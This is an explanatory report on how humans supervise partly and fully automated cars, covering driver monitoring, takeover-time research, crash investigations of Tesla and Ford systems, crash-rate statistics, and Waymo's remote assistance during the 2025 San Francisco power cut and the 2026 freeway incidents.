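| How it shows the mode or a warning | A light bar on the steering wheel | Messages and colours on the instrument display | Messages on the screen, then sounds |
| If the driver doesn't respond | Stops the car, turns on the hazard lights and contacts an emergency service | Slows the car while continuing to steer | Slows and stops the car, and turns on the hazard lights |
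| IIHS rating in 2024 | Marginal | Poor | Poor |

GM's light bar addresses mode confusion, since drivers can see it without looking down at the dashboard. GM and Ford also restrict hands-free driving to roads where there are usually no pedestrians or oncoming traffic. Tesla's system works in many more places, so its drivers have to watch for more kinds of hazards and may have less time to respond.

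The Tesla rating was for an earlier version, Full Self-Driving (Beta), with software from before the December 2023 recall, so it doesn't show how well the current monitoring works.

### The approval of Tesla's system in Europe

RDW approved FSD Supervised for use in the Netherlands in April 2026, after more than 18 months of assessment. Drivers don't have to hold the wheel, but their hands must be ready to take it immediately. The car monitors their eyes and whether their hands are available, warns them if they aren't attentive enough, and temporarily locks them out if they remain inattentive. According to Popa, drivers must also pass a tutorial and quiz before they first use the system.

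In August, Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* reported that EU rules allowed hands-free systems of this kind only on motorways, so Tesla was seeking an exemption. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* points out that if member states authorise the exemption, the European Commission must propose changes to Regulation 171. A closed committee's vote on Tesla's system would therefore help set the policy for other manufacturers too.

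The main dispute is about evidence. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs and 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. The authority also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving with the system and checked Tesla's statistical analysis. It requires monthly safety reports instead of the usual annual ones. But it hasn't published the test results or explained how it measured performance, saying it must protect commercially sensitive information.

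Tesla had pressed for this secrecy. Emails obtained by Reuters show that in April 2025 Tesla asked RDW to confirm that it would "never" release a particular document, and said it couldn't provide more information until this was settled. RDW told Reuters that it makes its own decisions about trade secrets. Oliver Carsten, a transport safety professor who has helped develop European rules on automated driving, saw no reason to keep details of the tests and Tesla's performance secret.

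A company may have good reason to keep its source code or camera design secret, but it has less reason to withhold the results of a driver-monitoring test. RDW first called FSD Supervised safer than other driver assistance because of its "continuous strict monitoring of the driver", and in June changed this to "at least as safe". Both claims depend on how often the monitor misses an inattentive driver, and RDW hasn't published that rate. ETSC's *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised* also asks how the car decides that a driver's hands are available, and whether it needs one hand or two.

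The distance driven on Dutch roads is far too short to show whether the system prevents or causes fatal crashes. In June, RDW reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had covered about 24 million kilometres without "any relevant incidents", an average of only 600 kilometres per car. The Netherlands has roughly five road deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, so one would expect about 0.1 deaths from ordinary driving over that distance. The record does suggest that failures are not frequent.

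Tesla's own studies provide little evidence about whether monitoring works on the people who need it. Seven traffic-safety researchers examined the studies for a Reuters investigation, republished as Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026). Tesla compared cars driven by its professional engineering drivers using the system with cars driven by ordinary owners. It had too few kilometres to compare crash rates, so it used signs such as hard braking and honking. Professional drivers know the system well and may supervise it much better than customers do. RDW says it did its own testing and did not rely on Tesla's published safety statistics.

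Pressure from other governments has led Tesla to change its system. France objected to the system's speed and driver monitoring, and a Swedish official questioned whether its name might mislead consumers, according to Gulf Times' *Tesla faces EU scepticism over automated-driving technology*. Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that in November RDW approved a change that lets the car exceed the speed limit by at most 10 per cent, down from 50. Tesla also tightened the driver monitoring and renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving.

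On 4 December, the French transport minister said that France would vote to authorise Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). The vote is due on 15 December. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. A rejection would invalidate the approvals that the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries have already given.

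## Does driver monitoring keep drivers ready to take over?

A camera can show that a driver is looking at the road, but the driver still has to notice a hazard, understand it and act before the car reaches it. Researchers have timed takeovers in simulators and filmed ordinary drivers for weeks, and US agencies have investigated crashes in which drivers didn't act in time.

### How long a takeover takes

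Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. They defined takeover time as the time from a takeover request, or from the start of a critical event, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean of the 520 average times reported for different conditions was 2.72 seconds. A car at 120 km/h travels about 91 metres in that time.

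The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. The table shows how much various conditions changed the average within the same study.

| Change in conditions | Effect on takeover time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More time available before the car reaches its limit | +1.35 seconds | Statistically significant |
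| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 seconds | Statistically significant |
| A visual task with both hands free | +0.29 seconds | Statistically significant |
| A takeover request, instead of none | −0.58 seconds | Statistically significant |
| A second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 seconds | Statistically significant |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 seconds | Five or fewer studies |
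| A request that the driver could anticipate | −0.54 seconds | Five or fewer studies |
| A sound or vibration, instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 seconds | Five or fewer studies |

Drivers who have more time to take over use more of it, for example to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, so a long takeover time can be a sign of care. A short one can be a sign of an emergency, and some studies found that drivers under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that takeover time alone doesn't show whether a takeover is safe, because safety also depends on how well the driver understands the situation.

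Average response times also don't show how slowly the drivers most likely to crash respond. Zhang and colleagues point out that the risk of collision depends on the slowest responses, and that the published averages leave out participants who never responded. They therefore decline to recommend a safe amount of time for taking over. Even if 99.9 per cent of drivers responded within the ten seconds that Regulation 157 normally guarantees, one million requests would produce 1,000 late responses.

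### Why real drivers may respond worse

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. In the rest, volunteers used a simulator and usually knew they would have to take over at some point. In 92 studies, the same people went through several conditions, which gave many of them practice. A commuter whose car has steered without trouble for six months has had no such warning or practice.

*Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), a simulator study of takeover displays, gives similar reasons why its reaction times may be shorter than those on real roads. Real drivers go longer without having to intervene, and some participants could predict roughly when the next request would come. But simulators can make people slower, because a crash does them no harm. Zhang and colleagues consider the simulator results more reliable for the direction of an effect, such as whether holding a phone slows drivers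 down, than for the exact number of seconds.

On real roads, drivers can resume steering before their attention recovers. Fourteen people near Boston each drove a Cadillac with GM's Super Cruise for a month. When the system asked them to resume steering, they took an average of 2.4 seconds if they had no hands on the wheel and 1.8 seconds if they had at least one hand on it. But they also began looking at the instrument display more, and their attention to the road didn't start to recover until about six seconds after the request.

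In the ten seconds before a request to take over, 80 per cent of drivers' glances were at the road and 6 per cent at the instrument display. In the ten seconds afterwards, 69 per cent were at the road and 24 per cent at the display. The drivers were probably trying to find out what the system had done. Super Cruise kept steering until they took over, so looking away from the road was less dangerous than if it had stopped steering at once. A message on the windscreen or a spoken explanation might let drivers keep their eyes on the road.

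At Level 2, a takeover request may never come, so much depends on how well drivers watch the road when nothing is happening.

### Four weeks with Volvo's Pilot Assist

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) studied 29 people who each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist system steered and controlled the speed, but drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel. The researchers used video to measure how often people ate, groomed themselves, used a phone or did other things that took their eyes and hands away from driving.

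Volvo updated the cars' software twice during the project, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before the updates, group B after the first, which improved the steering, and group C after the second, which made the warnings escalate. The table shows the share of motorway driving time each group spent on distracting activities.

| Group | Manual driving, weeks 1–2 | Manual driving, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
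|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it at first, but more than three times as distracted with it in the second half of the month. This looks like growing complacency, but the data cover little driving. Group B used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes in the last two weeks, so its 24.7 per cent distraction rate represents about nine minutes.

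Group C, which received the most insistent warnings, was the most distracted. It used the system for nearly 26 hours and was distracted about a third of the time from the start. The researchers had recruited group C differently and given it training that emphasised the system's benefits, so this result doesn't show that the warnings failed.

It is also unclear whether people get distracted because the car is steering or turn on Pilot Assist because they already want to do something else, such as eat breakfast. Either way, they are poorly prepared to take over while the system is on, but stricter monitoring would reduce distraction less if drivers responded by turning the system off and eating anyway.

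Large ratios from such studies should be read with similar care. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), a corrected summary of an earlier analysis of group A, reports that drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month with Pilot Assist. In the later analysis, drivers had both hands off the wheel for 6.2 per cent of the time with the system and 0.6 per cent without it. The odds ratio for that comparison has a 95 per cent interval of about 3 to 88, so the increase is real but its size is very uncertain.

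### How Tesla drivers learned the reminders

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) gave 14 people a Tesla Model 3 for a month. None had used partial automation before. At the time, Autopilot monitored drivers only by measuring the turning force on the wheel. If it detected none, it displayed an icon, a flashing blue light and an instruction to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver still didn't respond, it added sounds, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

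The participants drove just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot and received 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), about half came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough. Only 72 reminders escalated. Sixteen of those ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver.

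Between the first and fourth weeks, reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26 per cent, while the rate of escalations fell by 64 per cent. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road and how to silence a reminder by nudging the wheel. Around the time of a reminder, they looked away from the road more, did more things unrelated to driving and took their hands off the wheel again sooner.

A product team that tracked only escalations or response times would have thought the drivers were becoming more attentive. The nudge is like a click on "allow" by someone with approval fatigue, because it meets the system's requirement even if the person hasn't checked anything.

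Drivers adapted to the reminders, so Mueller and colleagues also conclude that a system that requires the right behaviour could teach better habits. A camera that requires several seconds of looking at the road would be harder to satisfy without paying attention than a sensor that responds to a nudge. The study can't show how well this works, because Autopilot didn't yet use its cabin camera for monitoring and it had no comparison group with a different system.

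### Where drivers look when Autopilot is on

Tesla owners who already know Autopilot seem to relax as soon as they turn it on. *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, a study of 16 owners on motorways, found a 32 per cent increase in the proportion of hands-free driving immediately after they engaged it. The owners also looked down and at the central screen more. Breaks or time limits may therefore do little for experienced users, because their attention drops before fatigue can set in.

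*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) analysed 290 occasions on which drivers turned Autopilot off in non-critical situations. With Autopilot on, drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time than they did while driving manually afterwards. During this period, 22 per cent of their glances down or at the central screen lasted more than two seconds, enough time for a car at 120 km/h to cover 67 metres. They didn't make up for this with longer looks at the road.

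These studies measured attention rather than crashes. Drivers may choose quiet stretches of road for long glances away from it, and emergency braking may cover some lapses. But the studies of Volvo and Tesla drivers found that people often use partial automation to do something else, even though Level 2 requires them to supervise the car at all times.

### The US investigation of Autopilot

NHTSA opened an investigation of Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles. By the time it closed the investigation in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes. It set about half aside, for instance because another driver was at fault or there was too little data. The other 467 fell into these groups:

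- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had unintentionally switched off the automatic steering.

NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a part. In 59 crashes, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. Five seconds is nearly twice the average takeover time in the experiments, so these drivers probably had enough time to react but weren't watching.

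Tesla's December 2023 recall was a software update that made the warnings more prominent, added checks when the driver turned on automated steering, and could suspend access after repeated inattention. NHTSA opened a second inquiry in April 2024 into whether this remedy was adequate. Updated cars had also crashed, and NHTSA objected that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and was easy for them to reverse.

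NHTSA's more recent investigations concern Full Self-Driving (FSD). In October 2025, it began examining 2.9 million cars after more than 50 reports of traffic violations, as well as several crashes. In March 2026, it escalated a separate investigation of 3.2 million cars, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). The concern is that FSD may fail to detect poor visibility or warn the driver about it. To compensate for that failure, a driver has to be paying attention rather than relying on warnings.

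### Ford BlueCruise and hands-free driving

Replacing Autopilot's steering sensors with cameras might not prevent similar crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes, has examined two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, which monitors drivers with a camera. In early 2024, Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night on motorways in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people in total.

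The two BlueCruise crashes show that camera monitoring doesn't guarantee a driver will respond to a stopped car in the lane ahead, a hazard that also featured in the Autopilot investigation, but they are too few to establish how often the camera misses an inattentive driver. A driver may face the road without noticing the car or realising that the system won't brake for it. In April 2026, a Claims Journal headline summarised the NTSB's wider view as "Hands-Free Driving Systems Do Not Improve Safety".

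### Drivers filmed asleep

In September 2026, Krishnamoorthi, the congressman who objected to Tesla's prompt for drowsy drivers, asked the US transportation secretary what NHTSA would do about Tesla drivers who sleep at the wheel. His letter cited an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos of people who appeared to be asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. He also asked whether NHTSA had tested the monitoring with the camera's view blocked.

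The videos show that people can get past the monitoring, but not how often they do, because drivers choose what to post. Better software may make the problem worse. Popa reports that one owner who admitted sleeping in the car told NBC that "as it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away". Bainbridge's argument about control rooms applies here, because a system that rarely fails gives its supervisor less reason to watch.

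A sleeping driver also needs far longer to take over than any Level 2 warning allows. Diederichs, Hermanns and colleagues (2025) let nine people nap in a driving simulator and measured how long they took to switch off the automation after an alarm. Over 33 drives, they took a minute and a half on average, long enough for a car at 120 km/h to travel three kilometres. The longest time was about three and a half minutes. The participants were under no time pressure and could probably have acted faster in an emergency.

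Tesla has both loosened and tightened its driver monitoring. In 2024, it stopped asking US drivers using FSD to put regular pressure on the wheel as long as the camera could see that they were attentive. In December 2025, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the latest version would allow texting in some traffic conditions, although texting while driving is illegal in most US states. In 2026, as European governments considered approving FSD, Tesla made the monitoring there stricter. The attention required of drivers in the same car can therefore vary by country and month, so older studies are a poor guide to current systems.

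Fatal crashes have continued. NHTSA has opened 46 special investigations of crashes involving Tesla's automation in the past decade, and more than a dozen of those crashes were fatal (Fortune, 2026). In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths identified in federal filings. Redactions in these filings often prevent outsiders from telling whether the driver was inattentive, had taken over or had no time to react.

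### The Texas crash and the accelerator

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 in Katy, Texas, drove straight through a junction where the road ends and traffic has to turn right. It hit a house and killed Marta Avila, aged 76, who was inside. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged FSD but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

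The driver said that the car was in self-driving mode. Police arrested him on a manslaughter charge, and he had not entered a plea by mid-July, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, so it is still unclear whether he pressed the accelerator deliberately, mistook it for the brake or misunderstood what the car was doing.

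Drivers need to be able to override the system with the accelerator, because the car may brake for a shadow with a lorry close behind or stop halfway across a junction. But people sometimes press the wrong pedal, and a driver whose feet have been idle for several minutes may have to find the brake in a hurry. A camera that tracks gaze can't prevent this mistake, because the driver may be looking at the danger while making it.

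A designer could let a gentle press of the accelerator speed the car up as usual but add safeguards for a sudden full press on a residential street. The car could sound an alarm, limit its acceleration and require a second action, such as releasing the pedal and pressing it again, before giving full power. Some cars already limit acceleration when a driver floors the pedal with an obstacle just ahead. Few emergencies require driving 70 mph in a 30 mph zone, but these safeguards would delay a driver who urgently needed to accelerate.

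After an override, the car also needs to show whether the driver or the system controls speed and steering. Pressing the accelerator could cancel the system's control of speed alone, or of steering too, and a driver who guesses wrong may expect the car to make a turn that it won't. The 111 Autopilot crashes in which drivers had accidentally switched off the steering show that this confusion can be dangerous. A message such as "you are controlling speed and steering", with a distinct sound, would help more than changing an icon's colour.

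The official accounts of the Texas crash also differ on whether FSD was engaged. The NTSB says the driver "had engaged" it at the time of the crash, while Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said it wasn't engaged, TTNews reports. Both descriptions may fit the same data, since the driver turned the system on and then overrode it. But crash statistics depend on which description the people compiling them use.

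### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

Tesla reported one crash per 7.08 million miles with Autopilot in the third quarter of 2024, compared with one per 1.29 million miles in Teslas without it and one per 670,000 miles for all US vehicles. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that Autopilot made a crash less than a tenth as likely per mile as in the average US vehicle.

In July 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, reported no convincing evidence that partial automation in Nissan and BMW models prevented crashes beyond the benefit of features such as automatic emergency braking. IIHS had already reported in 2020 that neither insurance claims nor field tests showed a safety benefit from adding automatic steering to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead.

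Much of the difference comes from how each side makes its comparison. Motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and drivers have used Autopilot mostly on motorways. Suppose cars crash 0.2 times per million miles on motorways and once per million miles elsewhere, and the system has no effect on safety. If drivers do 90 per cent of their automated miles on motorways but only 30 per cent of their manual miles, the rates look like this:

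| Type of driving | Motorway share | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| With the system | 90% | 0.28 |
| Without the system | 30% | 0.76 |

The system would appear to prevent 63 per cent of crashes even though it prevented none. Drivers may also turn it off in heavy rain or roadworks, which would add the most difficult miles to the manual total.

The cars and drivers being compared also differ. The average US car is more than 12 years old, while most Teslas are newer and have better brakes, structures and emergency systems. Tesla owners differ from other drivers in age and income. When the transport researcher Noah Goodall adjusted an earlier set of Tesla's figures for road type and driver age, Autopilot's apparent advantage largely disappeared.

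The definition of a crash also matters. Tesla counts crashes that set off an airbag or another active restraint, while the national average includes milder crashes reported to the police. Tesla attributes a crash to Autopilot if the system was on in the five seconds before impact, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. A crash ten seconds after the driver took over would count under NHTSA's rule but not under Tesla's.

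Insurance studies have the opposite weakness, because insurers usually know whether a car has the system but not whether it was on. If a system halved the risk of a crash whenever drivers used it, but they used it only in situations that account for 10 per cent of crashes, total crashes would fall by 5 per cent, which a study could easily miss. The insurance results make a large overall benefit unlikely, but they don't rule out a small one or a benefit on particular roads.

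A fairer comparison would use the same car model on the same roads in similar conditions. It would count every crash above a fixed severity, including those soon after a takeover, since a poor handover can cause them. Manufacturers have most of the necessary data but publish little of it.

### Better monitoring, tighter limits or no watching driver

IIHS argues for stronger safeguards. It reasons that people respond to escalating reminders, so more drivers should stay attentive if the system checks their eyes as well as their hands and they can't silence it by nudging the steering wheel. The Tesla study supports the claim that people respond to these reminders, but nobody has shown in a controlled trial that stricter monitoring reduces crashes. A manufacturer could test stricter monitoring by randomly assigning it to some cars and comparing how quickly drivers with and without it brake for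 hazards that the driving system misses.

The case for limiting partial automation is that people are bad at supervising it. Since 2017, the NTSB has recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Limiting hands-free driving to mapped motorways, as GM and Ford do, reduces the number of hazards that a distracted driver has to notice. But it can't remove every hazard, as the crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise show, and it would deprive careful drivers of help on other roads.

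Google's self-driving unit, now Waymo, went further and gave up on systems that need a watching driver in favour of cars that need no human driver. In tests in 2013, Google employees had napped and put on make-up while its prototype drove on motorways, although they knew they had to supervise it. Passengers in a driverless car never have to take over, but the car must be able to handle every situation within its operating area or stop safely. A Level 3 car still depends on a person to take over, and that person may have been reading for an hour.

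Carmakers can also reverse the roles, so the person drives and the software steps in when the driver makes a mistake. Automatic emergency braking works this way, and Reagan and colleagues cite repeated evidence that cars with these crash-avoidance features have fewer crashes. Drivers stay in practice because they do the driving, and a lapse of attention is dangerous only if the software misses the same hazard. But many people buy partial automation to make driving less work, so the disadvantage is as much commercial as technical.

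## How do people supervise cars that have no driver?

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers at Level 4, with nobody in the driver's seat. People supervise such cars from a distance in one of two ways. In remote driving, a person steers, accelerates and brakes over a data connection. In remote assistance, the car's software does all the driving, and a person answers a question or suggests a path. If the connection freezes, a remote driver loses sight of the road while still responsible for steering, but a car with remote assistance can keep driving or stop.

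### How a car gets an answer

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car approaching roadworks with cones in an unusual pattern. The software detects the cones but can't determine which lane they close, so it sends a request to a remote assistant.

The assistant sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video to see what happened just before. They then indicate which lane is closed. In harder cases, they can tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path around an obstacle.

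The software keeps driving while it waits for an answer, then checks the answer against what the sensors detect. It can reject a suggestion or delay acting on it, for example if a cyclist is about to enter the proposed path. Waymo says the software usually resolves the question before anyone answers.

This is a clarifying question like those software agents send their users. At May Mobility, another driverless car company, assistants can also approve a manoeuvre outside the car's usual limits, which is closer to an approval prompt.

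### What the companies disclose

In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only give advice. It said a truck that gets no answer should still be able to reach safety, for example by pulling off the freeway. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely, but only as a last resort. The table combines the companies' replies with follow-up answers from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

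| Company | Can staff drive remotely? | Where they work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No, but a tool can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Median of 150 milliseconds from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Texas and California | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | No | United States | 333 milliseconds at worst |
| May Mobility | No | Michigan | Usually 100 to 140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
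| Aurora | No | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |

Waymo said in its reply that it had never used the 2 mph tool outside training. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half work in the Philippines, but only US staff handle collisions and contact with the police. On average, a car gets its answer in "a matter of seconds", including the time the assistant takes to study the scene.

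Markey's office objects to the longer connection delay from the Philippines and to Waymo accepting Philippine driving licences from assistants there. The extra tenth of a second matters little if the assistant needs several seconds to answer and the car is still driving itself. It would matter much more in remote driving, where research cited by the office suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can be dangerous. Knowledge of local rules is a more serious concern, because an assistant can misread a road sign even with a fast connection.

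A remote assistant's wrong answer can get past the car's own checks. According to Markey's office, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. The car's software can reject a path that leads into a cyclist it has detected, but it is less able to reject a wrong answer about something it needed help identifying.

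All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles get help. One of the best-known public figures dates from 2023, when Cruise, a General Motors robotaxi company that has since closed, said its cars received remote assistance every four to five miles. That figure is a poor guide to current cars, and Waymo says its own rate per mile has fallen materially. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote staff, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

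### When every car needs help at once

An invented example shows how few assistants a company needs on a normal day. Suppose 3,000 cars each send one request every five hours, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The company receives 600 requests an hour, which take five hours of work to answer, so five people are busy on average. If the requests are independent, a team of 12 would be large enough about 99.8 per cent of the time.

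A city-wide event makes many cars send requests for the same reason at the same time. If requests multiply by fifty, the company needs about 250 assistants. With only 70, the system would fail even if each assistant worked as quickly and accurately as before. If cars stop until they get an answer, the wait would settle at about 15 minutes, and more than 2,000 of the 3,000 cars would be stationary at any moment.

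Something similar happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation and wait for it before crossing. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) says its cars handled the outage for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars blocked junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm.

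Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the remaining cases staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it. Waymo cautions that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the city's transport planning authority, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have counted stops rather than cars. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day.

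*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and another blocked fire crews on their way to the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline had the same weakness as the remote assistance service, because the event that stopped the cars also made more people call about them.

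Waymo has since made several changes:

- An alert warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.
- Staff can mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there send fewer requests.
- Hotline dispatchers receive more training, and a new system ranks problems by urgency.

Reducing the number of requests can work better than hiring. In the example above, if marking the area reduced the surge from fifty times the normal rate to ten times, about 50 assistants would be busy and a staff of 70 could handle the requests. But this only works for power cuts. An earthquake or a flood could cause thousands of cars to need help with a different problem. Waymo declined to tell city supervisors when it would increase its capacity to respond.

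A car that asks a person for confirmation may wait only a few seconds on a quiet day, but during a surge, when hundreds of cars are waiting, it can block a junction. The threshold for asking should therefore depend on the length of the queue. Waymo says it introduced its confirmation rules out of caution when its service was small and is now adapting them to its current scale.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called the stalled cars an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the software. Stanford CIS, a university centre for internet law, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free them in a particular order. An assistant who helps one car at a time can't easily do that. Someone also has to supervise the whole fleet and decide when to take it off the road.

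### The freeway incidents of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries.

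According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, the DMV had already imposed restrictions after similar cases in May, when Waymo cars drove into construction zones, and Waymo had made corrections. The ban will last until the company shows that its latest corrections work.

It is unclear what part remote staff played, because neither the DMV's explanation to KQED nor Waymo's statement to Sataua mentions them. The cars may have sent no request, driven on before an answer came, or followed a wrong answer. Each failure needs a different remedy. If the software classified the closed road as open and sent no request, more assistants, better training and faster connections would have made no difference.

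Waymo's crash record is strong. The company found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026. An independent study by IIHS, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

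These figures are compatible with the ban because they average over all kinds of driving. Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California only in November 2025, so freeway construction zones can make up very little of the total. The crash count also excludes cars that drive past construction workers without hitting anyone or that delay an ambulance. MIT researcher Bryan Reimer told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software, so data from older miles may not reflect how the current cars drive.

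The crash record also can't show how much remote assistance contributes, because it measures the software and the staff together. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) argues that regulators should judge the two together. The record is good evidence of how they perform together in ordinary conditions, but not when staff are overwhelmed.

### What passengers and emergency workers can do

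A Waymo passenger can press a button to make the car pull over, but the software chooses where to stop, so the car may not stop immediately. Passengers can also call support staff from the car's screen or the app, and staff contact them if the software detects an interrupted trip. Waymo advises passengers in a stopped car to stay seated and belted, but they may get out if they think it best. If the car can't continue, a roadside team comes and drives the passenger onward.

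These controls help little when a moving car makes a mistake. In ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), a passenger said that in May his car "went through the cones and then sped up straight away". A passenger who notices this cannot reach a wheel or pedals, and a call to support may take longer than the danger lasts.

Emergency workers have more options. San Francisco's firefighters first try to direct a car with hand signals. If that fails, they speak to the company through the car's external microphone and speaker. If staff can't get the car to move, the company can release it for a firefighter to drive. Dispatchers can also message companies to keep cars away from an emergency. At a shooting in Austin, a police officer got into a Waymo car and drove it out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's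 remote human operators* (2026).

Manual control is a useful backup, but it takes emergency workers away from the emergency. City officials and Waymo agree that companies rely too much on these workers to move stopped cars. During the power cut, dispatchers asked Waymo at 5.43 pm to remove a car blocking a street near a fire, and one dispatcher was still on hold ten minutes later.

Reports from the public often reach the company indirectly. San Francisco identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars on the day of the power cut, compared with six the Saturday before. Calls to 311, the city's non-emergency number, accounted for 32 of them, and others came from 911 calls, fire officials and bus or tram drivers. The city then had to contact the company. These reports could reveal problems that remote assistance misses, because a passer-by can see that a car is blocking a tram even if its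 software has sent no request for help. But they can only help during the incident if they reach someone who can act on that car.

### Is this better than a watching driver?

Remote assistants don't have to watch for hours in case something goes wrong, which is the task people do worst in partly automated cars. An assistant gets a specific question, looks at the scene for a few seconds and answers. Assistants can still get tired, since Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, but companies can train them, schedule breaks and check their answers. A car maker can't do any of this for an ordinary driver.

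An assistant can't catch problems that the software doesn't recognise. Suppose the software would mishandle 100 situations without help, and it requests help in 80 of them. If assistants answer 95 per cent of those requests correctly and the car follows their advice in time, they prevent 76 mistakes. Perfect assistants would prevent only four more. No assistant sees the other 20 situations, though a driver watching the road might have prevented some of those mistakes.

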